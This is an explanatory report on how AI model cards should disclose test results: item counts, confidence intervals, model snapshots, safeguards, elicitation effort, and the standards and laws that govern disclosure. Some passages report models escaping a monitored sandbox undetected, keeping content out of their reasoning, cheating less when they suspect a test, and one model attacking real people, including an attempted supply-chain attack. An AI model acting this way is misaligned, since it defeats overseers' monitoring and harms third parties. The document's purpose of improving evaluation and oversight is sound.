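In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's successor, gives the preview's scores as 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium reasoning effort and, as The Decoder reported, 41% at low effort. On 100 tasks, a drop from 76% to 53% is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The two models differed in the ways that came up in the FrontierMath dispute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested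 a version without that training.

This mismatch is the less harmful kind for a safety claim, because the test overstated what the public could use. An early test of Claude Mythos Preview did the opposite and understated what a newer snapshot could do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The first snapshot completed an attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer snapshot succeeded in six of ten. The newer snapshot also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

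Each snapshot had only ten attempts, so the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance, and UK AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. Anthropic's partners received the newer snapshot, according to The Decoder. If Anthropic had ruled out a capability because the first snapshot couldn't complete Cooling Tower, the conclusion would have been wrong for the model its partners received.

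McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to label each snapshot and state whether it is identical to the released model. A developer that tested only an earlier snapshot should estimate how much its capability differs from the released model's, for example by running both on another benchmark that is still hard enough to separate them.

### Which safeguards were on

Because refusals can hide what a model knows, readers need to know which safeguards were active, how many items the model refused, and how hard the developer tried to get around the refusals. Describing the safeguards may take only a sentence. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

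The number of refusals can change the meaning of a result. In another experiment, UK AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) covered the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. It refused to try in 64% of all episodes, which the 45% excludes. Across all episodes, it escaped without raising an alarm about 16% of the time ($0.36 \times 0.45$).

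The 45% success rate per attempt better indicates what the model could do if someone overcame its refusals, while the 16% better indicates what happens when someone simply asks. Earlier models had succeeded in less than 15% of their attempts. A developer who compared the 16% with that figure would make Claude Mythos 5.2 look no more capable than its predecessors, even though its success rate per attempt was at least three times as high.

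Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 report, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. Training a model to stop refusing may damage its other abilities. A developer who wants to rule out a capability should therefore test both versions and base the conclusion on the higher score.

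### How hard the developer tried

A low score may also be due to poor prompts, missing tools or too little computing power. UK AISI, for example, deliberately limits models when it estimates their cyber capability. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness so that it can compare models over time, and it states that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the token limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. On the cyber ranges, UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that more would probably still help. The low limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a score obtained under it would be a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

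McCaslin and colleagues give hypothetical results for one model under three test conditions. The last column applies the 60% threshold from their other example.

| Test conditions | Mean score | 95% interval | Whole interval below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1% to 52.5% | Yes |
| Better harness | 52.6% | 47.9% to 57.3% | Yes |
| Better harness, more computing power, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9% to 68.5% | No |

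A developer who stopped after the first or second row would conclude that the model lacked the capability. The third row may overstate what a novice could achieve, but an expert with a laboratory might be able to pick the best of five answers. The developer would need to explain why such an expert isn't a concern.

Reed and colleagues examined three reports and found full details of elicitation in none of them. OpenAI's o3 report acknowledges that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". This is a problem for any claim that a model lacks a capability, because a lower bound of 47% is compatible with a true ability of 47% or 90%. A developer making such a claim has to give some reason to think that the bound is close to the model's real limit.

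A developer can describe its prompts, tools, computing limits and staff time to show that it tried at least as hard as the attackers it is worried about, though it cannot prove that it found the best possible prompt. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer, in which six researchers worked for eight weeks and outside specialists spent another 120 hours on adversarial prompts. The researchers also read transcripts to find failures caused by the test set-up. Readers learn much more from these details than from "We used custom fine-tuning."

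### The average and the worst case

In the same invented example, the model averages 47.3% over ten runs and reaches 68.8% in its best one. The average describes typical behaviour, but for dangerous knowledge the best run may matter more, since a single correct set of instructions could be enough to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues expect that most cards should report both scores.

A maximum score means little without the number of runs. If scores in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the best of ten runs would average about 60%, and the best of 100 about 68%. A developer could therefore keep the maximum below a threshold just by doing fewer runs.

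The prompt may also explain the best run's score, since in the example that run used a more academic framing. If the framing raised the score, an attacker could use it every time, and 68.8% would be more like the attacker's average than a lucky result. The developer should rerun the test with that prompt before treating the result as an outlier.

Averages can also hide rare but serious behaviour. UK AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge 43 times. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The challenge is usually scored on whether the model retrieves a hidden piece of data, so an average score would not have reflected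 these actions. UK AISI has since stopped routinely allowing internet access in its cyber tests.

### Comparing the model with people

A score of 54% is hard to interpret unless readers know how well people do. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

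Reed and colleagues disclose that even that comparison was flawed, because only the experts had answered the harder multiple-response version of the Virology Capabilities Test. This mismatch exaggerates the model's relative ability, so the comparison can't support a claim that the model is better than experts. It could still support a rule-out, because a model that scores below experts even on an easier format is probably weaker than they are. The opposite mismatch is worse for safety, since the model might then score below experts only because its questions were harder.

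The human score is also an estimate. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A developer who sets a threshold at the experts' average should allow for an error of about ten points either way in that threshold, as well as the error in the model's score. The card should also disclose who the experts were, how the developer recruited them, and whether they answered only questions in their own specialty. If virologists have to answer questions about plant genetics, for example, the baseline will understate what experts can do in their own fields.

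### When the model suspects a test

All of these disclosures assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is in one, its score will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

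A small experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. When the prompt included one more line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had little effect on the older Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The task was also artificial, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

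A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Let $a$ be the share of items that the model treats as a test, $f_T$ its failure rate on those items and $f_U$ its failure rate on the rest. As the number of items grows, the measured failure rate settles at

$$a f_T + (1-a) f_U$$

Suppose a model fails 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and that it suspects a test on 96% of items. The measured failure rate will be about 8%. With 50 items, the 95% interval around 8% runs from 3% to 19%. With 5,000 items, it runs from 7.3% to 8.8%. The extra items reduce sampling error but not bias, because the failure rate in ordinary use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, is still 34%.

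The invented card's 50 newly written prompts would show whether the model had memorised the published ones. But if the new prompts look as much like a test, the model could recognise both sets as tests and refuse both, so comparing the scores might not show how it responds when it doesn't recognise a test.

A model can consider that it might be in a test and then reject the idea or behave the same way regardless, so the 96% does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong. Anthropic's own measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 is narrower, with an investigator examining the model's internal activity and a judge deciding whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and complains that the card offers little or no estimate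 of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader can't tell whether the 43% consists mostly of trivial choices or of harmful actions that the model decided against.

A card should state how often the model recognised the test, how the developer measured this, and how much the recognition changed the result. The developer can estimate the change by running the same items with and without a cue that they are a test, as peralice did. The estimate will probably be too low, because the model may already suspect a test when there is no cue. Searching the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is also unreliable. UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, so a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

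When a model suspects it is being tested, that weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. In later simulations, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. UK AISI has listed test recognition and the limited number of scenarios as reasons for caution about its sabotage tests of earlier Claude models.

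### Details that are dangerous to publish

Some of this information, such as hazardous test questions and prompts that got past a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. Developers may also regard their elicitation methods as trade secrets.

Only some of what readers need is dangerous to publish. The number of items, the threshold, the snapshot and the number of refusals would hardly help an attacker. Developers can often redact the rest instead of leaving it out. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons, but gave no example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. One example question with the pathogen's name removed would have shown which, and publishing one question carries little risk that later models will learn the test.

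Some details are unsafe to publish even in redacted form. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Their standard then counts these details as disclosed. The body could confirm, for example, that the developer's attempts to get around the safeguards followed good practice, without describing those attempts.

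The value of such a statement depends on what the outside reviewers saw and whether they were free to criticise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose both for their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing. After its feedback, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all their conclusions.

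An internal check can catch mistakes, but it is weaker than an external one because the reviewers work for the company whose model they are judging. For example, Anthropic removed text that could increase misuse or reveal commercial secrets from the public version of a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and made it available to its own Stress-Testing Team.

A developer's veto weakens even an outside review, because the public sees only the reviews the developer allowed. If a developer commissioned three reviews and blocked the two critical ones, the third reviewer could still truthfully state that nobody had redacted the review. Developers could avoid suspicion of this by limiting their veto to hazardous and confidential details and announcing each review before it begins.

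## What do standards and laws ask for, and do published cards comply?

Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have published several documents on how to report AI test results, and these groups agree on much of what readers need. Nearly all of this advice is voluntary. The laws require less detail, and some of the required information goes to regulators instead of the public.

### What STREAM asks for

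STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed of these documents on safety claims. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat the test is relevant to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and how the results are interpreted. Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and providing the further details it lists earns the full point.

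Three of the criteria cover most of what is missing from "refuses 98% of harmful requests":

- Criterion 2.i is about the number of items. At a minimum, the developer gives the number of "unique questions or other items that models were evaluated against". If the developer used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and an explanation of how the developer chose the subset.
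- Criterion 2.ii is about format and scoring. The minimum is the form of the answers, such as multiple choice or a written procedure. For full credit, the developer also explains any scoring detail that readers wouldn't guess and that could affect the result, and briefly justifies any departure from the test designers' method.
- Criterion 4.ii is about uncertainty. The minimum is a confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as a standard error. Full credit also requires the number of runs, and the uncertainty has to appear in the text, in a table or in a clearly labelled graph.

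STREAM formally covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but if a grader applied these three criteria to the invented card, the original line would earn no credit on any of them. The rewritten entry would earn full credit for 2.i and 4.ii, because it reports a result of 49 of 50 on prompts drawn at random from 400, with a 95% Wilson interval and the number of runs (one). It would still earn no credit for 2.ii, because it omits the form of the replies and the rule for counting a refusal.

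McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the model report itself, because they want readers to find all the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's designers published human scores in their own paper and the developer's card leaves them out, the card gets no credit for them. Including them adds little work, since copying a few numbers from a paper takes minutes. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote example answers for every criterion and found that a few sentences are often enough.

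STREAM's criterion 4.ii largely lets the developer choose the uncertainty measure, so a card could report 50 refusals out of 50 with a normal-approximation interval of 100% to 100% and probably still get full credit.

The criterion also doesn't require developers to say whether an interval covers variation between questions or only variation between runs. In the example answer for 4.ii, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation between runs is 8.2 points, which over ten runs is enough to produce an interval about that wide. The example therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. On a test of 48 questions, the length in another of the examples, including that uncertainty would widen the interval from about five points either way to about ten if question difficulty were evenly spread. In NIST's terms,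 the narrow interval describes benchmark accuracy, but a reader worried about misuse needs generalized accuracy, so a developer who copied the example could mislead that reader without noticing.

Developers must name the test variant if several exist, label each model snapshot, and describe their role if they helped create the benchmark. No criterion specifically addresses the dataset revision or who ran the test.

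STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as outsiders can see the flaws. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

### NIST's two drafts

NIST has written two relevant documents, one on running benchmarks and one on model documentation. The first, NIST AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST wrote the practices for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI, and outside evaluators.

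According to the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft of AI 800-2 calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. Princeton's response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, reports that NIST also suggests evaluators consider publishing the result for each item as well as the total, which would let readers run a paired comparison of two models. NIST describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and cautions that the statistical analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format.

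The Princeton researchers disagree with NIST's draft mainly about repeated runs. The draft treats the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and want NIST to warn evaluators against presenting a single run as proof that a model performs reliably. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs of each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but their combined measure of reliability barely improved, so a buyer can't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

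The number of runs per prompt should depend on the card's claim. NIST's position is easier to defend when a card reports only an average, because new prompts then improve the estimate more than repeated ones. But a card that says a model refuses *reliably* needs repeated runs, because an attacker can send the same request again.

The other draft, from July 2026, covers the model card itself. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a template, NIST AI 300-1, in which each field is required, recommended or optional. The template is voluntary too, so a developer who leaves out a required field just can't claim to follow the standard. NIST intends to pass the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, where it may change again.

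In the default profile for models, the required fields mostly identify the model, the document and the licence. Test results and documentation of the test dataset are only recommended. Confidence intervals and information about third-party evaluation are optional. The evaluation section has no separate field for the number of items tested. A card could therefore state "refuses 98% of harmful requests", give no other detail about the test, and still conform. This is odd because, according to the draft, measures of uncertainty help readers decide whether performance claims are "stable enough to support deployment decisions".

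The template is lenient because it has to suit every kind of AI model, including small predictive ones with no safety implications, and because, as Amironesei and Dunietz point out, very thorough documents can overwhelm readers and are hard to keep up to date. They also allow any interested party to write a stricter profile for a particular use, in which optional fields can become required. A group of safety institutes could, for example, require intervals, item counts and the evaluator's identity in a profile for dangerous-capability tests.

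The template has stronger requirements for identifying the dataset revision. A developer who documents a test dataset must give enough information for a reader to tell whether a dataset is the one described, although NIST relaxes this when the developer doesn't have the information or can't reveal it.

The draft's definition of a model is too narrow for safety claims because it covers only the architecture and parameters, not components such as filters that check the model's replies. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters, so they would count as one model, even though they differ in the safeguards that affect a refusal rate. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this problem and ask reviewers how to widen the definition without covering whole AI systems.

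### Advice for outside evaluators

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is mainly for third parties who run existing benchmarks. The network has ten members, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still cites the draft version.

The network recommends a power analysis where possible, to work out in advance how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. It also recommends running several trials per item and reporting results with a standard error, confidence interval or credible interval. Evaluators should label each version of a test consistently and record the model version, the company that served the model, the settings and the commit hash of the code. They should also state whether safeguards were on and report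 any output suggesting that the model identified the task as a possible test.

The network advises evaluators who improve their prompts by trial and error to do so on one part of the benchmark and report the score from another, because the prompts may suit the questions they were tuned on unusually well. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score. If the developer of the invented card did this with all 400 test prompts, it would have 80 to 120 left. A perfect score on 80 test prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3.7%, by the one-sided 95% bound, compared with about 0.75% for a perfect score on all 400. Splitting the benchmark reduces the bias from tuning but increases the statistical uncertainty, so a card should give the size of the final set as well as the size of the benchmark.

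The network also advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large discrepancy. This is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, such as a hosting service that cuts replies short, but it could also make evaluators' results match the developer's too often. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores differ will fix the errors that cause disagreement and miss any that both parties share. Evaluators could avoid this by running the same checks whatever the score, or by publishing the first result alongside the corrected one.

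Much of safety testing is outside the document's scope. It covers automated tests of capability, such as a set of questions about virology. It leaves out refusal tests, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of uplift, which measure how much an AI model improves a person's performance on a task. NIST has begun to fill the last of these gaps. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about such studies. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

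*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal department for innovation and science (ISED), covers every kind of evaluation and applies to developers as well as outsiders. It lists five things evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpreting the results, and any conflict of interest. It is the most direct of these documents about who ran the test, since its recommendations include disclosing the evaluator's relationship with the model's developer.

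ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Those figures match the Wilson interval, whereas the normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.

ISED then compares this model with one that scores 87 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think either is better. That is right for these scores, but overlap is a poor test when both models answered the same questions. Suppose the second model had scored 90, by getting the same 83 questions right and seven more. The intervals would still overlap, but if the models were equally good, all seven questions on which they differed would favour the same model less than 2% of the time.

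On test versions, ISED asks when the evaluator's dataset was created, which languages it uses, and whether it is public. It also proposes that evaluators never release a benchmark in full, because developers might train on it, deliberately or not. Withholding items protects future scores but makes the current score harder to check. To address this, ISED proposes telling the public how the evaluator built and validated the hidden items, and sharing sensitive material only with trusted bodies.

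The five documents compare as follows.

| Document | Sample size | Uncertainty | Test version | Who ran it | Limits of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Items tested, length of the full test, choice of subset | Interval or other measure, with number of runs | Variant of the test, but no separate criterion for the revision | No separate criterion | Results that would change the conclusion |
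| AI 800-2 draft, by NIST | Trials per item, weighed against cost | Interval or standard error | Record of the test's settings | Written for developers and outsiders alike | Qualified claims |
| AI 300-1 draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz | No separate field | Optional | Dataset documentation recommended | Third-party evaluation optional | Recommended if tests reveal limits that users might miss |
| Best practice, by the international network | Power analysis where possible, several trials per item | Standard error or interval | Version label and commit hash | Written for outsiders | Definition of what the test covers, signs that the model suspected a test |
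| Guidance by ISED | Not listed separately | Interval for almost all tests | Date and nature of the dataset | Relationship with the developer | Contexts in which the result applies |

AI 300-1 is the document closest to a template for model cards, but a developer who followed only that could leave out most of what a reader needs. Following all five documents would lead the developer to disclose nearly all of it.

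### What the law requires

This guidance is voluntary. The legal duties come from a few statutes on the most capable models, and none of them requires developers to report the number of items, a confidence interval or the dataset revision in a public model card.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Before releasing a new one, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law therefore requires some disclosure of who ran the tests, but it lets the developer decide how much detail to give about the results. A developer could comply by reporting a score without mentioning the sample.

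SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A violation can cost up to $1 million. This rule could in principle apply to a developer who tested a model 27 times for weapons knowledge and published only the lowest score. It probably wouldn't apply to the invented card's refusal rate. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and most harmful requests don't involve harm on that scale.

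New York's RAISE Act came close to setting a stricter rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, but not to publish those records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce systemic risks. To show that they comply, developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a developer who doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. As the international network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

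- internal validity, which means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test;
- external validity, which means that the result also holds in real conditions;
- reproducibility, which means that someone else can repeat the test and get the same result.

A developer could hardly demonstrate all three to a regulator without stating the sample, the settings and the version of the test. But the full account goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code asks developers to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator may therefore know details that the public card omits, such as that a score came from 50 prompts.

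The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a framework for evaluating advanced AI models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start to use it. Readers therefore can't check a model card against the framework. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to publish details about benchmark results.

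Secrecy is a weak objection to a law that only requires developers to disclose details such as the number of questions or the width of an uncertainty interval. A better objection is that testing methods change quickly, so a statute that prescribed one kind of interval or one number of runs could soon be out of date. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to state what they did, without prescribing a method.

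### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with the chemical and biological sections of OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures ordinary practice, not failure to follow the standard.

For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, and the group then settled their disagreements. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so they understood the criteria well but were scoring the reports against their own idea of good reporting.

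Out of 23 criteria, at least one report met 16 in part or in full, and eight of those in full. (STREAM's total of 28 includes alternatives, such as separate criteria for human and automated grading.) No report met the other seven. The figure of 16 flatters the industry, because it takes the best entry for each criterion from any of the reports. Individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
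|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best results, on two tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

These percentages are a rough guide to how informative a report was, since they weight every criterion equally. STREAM's criteria include both the item count and a prediction of how future models will score, but a missing item count usually hurts a reader's understanding more.

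For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Each company therefore left out a detail that at least one competitor had published for a version of the same test, which makes it hard to argue that secrecy or cost prevented disclosure. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies could improve quickly by copying one another.

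The seven criteria that nobody met are harder to explain as oversights. They include full details of elicitation and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Full elicitation details let outsiders criticize the developer for what it failed to try, and committing to a threshold may oblige it to delay a release because of a later score.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Other companies had published no report for their leading models, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison, so typical practice in 2025 was probably worse than the table suggests.

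### How many claims can an outsider check?

A card can meet many of STREAM's criteria and still make claims that nobody outside the company can confirm. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether outsiders could validate claims using only the information released alongside them. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six fields, and found that only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable.

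Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. If they were a random sample of all such claims, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that outsiders could check would run from 13% to 33%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each document contributes about four claims on average, and a developer who is vague about one result is likely to be vague about the next.

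A claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true. The audit measures how much readers have to rely on the developer's word, but it doesn't estimate how often the developer is wrong.

The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and outsiders' lack of access to what they would need to repeat the test. A card that reports only "Refuses 98% of harmful requests" has all three problems. It doesn't define "harmful requests", describe the procedure, or name the prompt set so that outsiders can obtain it. A developer can fix the first two problems with a few more sentences. The third is harder to fix if the prompts are hazardous or the developer keeps them private to prevent contamination. An outside body then has to run or inspect the test.

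The audit's result is consistent with the much larger Evaluation Cards database, in which 96.5% of records lacked at least one basic setting. Because the two studies used different methods and different kinds of evidence, their agreement makes it less likely that either result comes from an unusually strict rubric or from gaps in data collection.

### Cards from 2026

Recent cards give more detail on some points than the 2025 reports did, but reporting quality still varies from test to test. SpaceXAI's Virology Capabilities Test entry for Grok 4.6 gives neither the number of questions nor the answer format, so it would miss STREAM's minimum for both 2.i and 2.ii.

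Anthropic's September card and OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 are much clearer about what each company tested. Readers of either can tell which configuration a refusal rate describes, which is the kind of detail STREAM's elicitation criteria call for.

The frontier companies have made less visible progress in stating the limits of their claims. None of the three 2025 reports specified which results would overturn the developer's conclusion, and Mowshowitz's complaint about the CB-2 threshold suggests that Anthropic still hadn't done so in November 2026.

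These examples are a few entries from very long documents, so they can't show whether reporting as a whole has improved since 2025. Finding out would take a new comparison of complete cards, with several people scoring each one.

The baseline for disclosure is much lower for smaller open-weight models. A developer can fill in every required field of Hugging Face's result file without meeting the minimum for any of the three STREAM criteria described above.

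Government testers have shown that it is practical to report labelled error bars even in quick work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. In three sentences, the chart's caption explains what the benchmark measures, whether higher or lower scores are worse, and that the error bars are 95% confidence intervals. But someone who reads only the developer's card won't see the chart, and under STREAM's rule the developer would get credit for those details only if its own card repeated them.

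## What should the card say?

The guidance documents list dozens of things to report, but a developer writing one line about a refusal test needs a shorter list. Twelve facts cover most of what a reader needs to know, and for the invented card they fit into three sentences.

### Twelve facts, in order of importance

The list below ranks facts by how badly a reader could go wrong without them and by whether the reader could find them some other way. For example, the confidence interval comes tenth because readers can calculate it from "49 of 50", whereas nobody outside the company can work out how many times the developer ran the test.

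| | Fact | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Items passed, items tested and items in the full test | A result from 50 prompts is as strong as one from 5,000 |
| 2 | Metric, and who or what marked the replies, with its version | Every reply counted as a refusal was harmless |
| 3 | Model snapshot and active safeguards | The score applies to another version, or to the model without its filters |
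| 4 | How the developer chose the items | The items are a fair sample of the full test |
| 5 | Number of runs, and whether the score is the average, the best or the only one | A lucky run is typical |
| 6 | A conclusion that the result does not support | A model that refuses single requests in English is safe in general |
| 7 | Who ran the test, and their stake in the model | An outsider confirmed the score |
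| 8 | Harness and settings | A gap between two scores comes from the models alone |
| 9 | Dataset revision | Two scores with the same benchmark name cover the same items |
| 10 | Interval, with its type and level | A lead of two points is real |
| 11 | Official status | The benchmark's maintainers produced or accepted the score |
| 12 | Date of the run | The result describes a hosted model as it is today |

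This order suits a refusal rate. If a developer instead uses a low score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the harness and settings should come first, because a weak set-up can produce a low score even when the model has the capability. The dataset revision matters more when a card compares two models than when it reports a single score.

The sixth fact is the hardest to write, because the developer has to guess which wrong conclusion readers are likely to draw. Readers who see a refusal rate may well assume that the model will keep refusing someone who tries repeatedly. The card should therefore state if the developer sent each prompt only once.

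### The example in three sentences

With invented names for the model and the benchmark, the text beside the score could read:

> Example-7B refused 49 of 50 harmful English requests that we drew at random from the 400 in HarmSet v1.2 (98%; 95% Wilson interval 89.5% to 99.6%). We sent each request once, on 12 October 2026, using our own harness and the released weights without filters. Two of our staff graded the responses and counted any usable help as a failure. HarmSet's maintainers have not checked the result, and this test did not cover repeated attempts, other languages or harmless requests.

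This covers all twelve facts except the detailed settings, such as the temperature, which can go in a fuller record. Because there was only one failure, the developer could also describe it in general terms. A rude joke and working instructions for a nerve agent would each count as one failure in 50, but readers would react very differently.

The model also refused 46 of 50 newly written prompts. The card should report that result in a separate row directly below the first, with its own interval (81.2% to 96.8%). It is arguably better evidence of how the model behaves, because the model can't have memorised those prompts.

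### The same result in Hugging Face's format

Hugging Face's result file could record the test on the public prompts as follows:

```yaml
- dataset:
    id: example-org/harmset
    task_id: refusal_rate
    revision: 7c1e04b
  value: 98.0
  date: "2026-10-12"
  source:
    url: "LINK TO THE FULL RECORD"
    name: "Full test record"
    user: example-developer
  notes: >-
    49/50 refused (95% Wilson 89.5-99.6); random 50 of 400;
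    one run; English; released weights of 1 October, no filters;
    own harness v0.3, temperature 1, max 2000 tokens;
    two staff marked any usable help as failure;
    self-reported, not checked by maintainers; no evidence on
    repeated attempts, other languages or harmless requests
```

The format has dedicated fields for the dataset revision and the date. The task name partly identifies the metric, and the source partly identifies who produced the result. Everything else, including the number of prompts, has to go in the notes.

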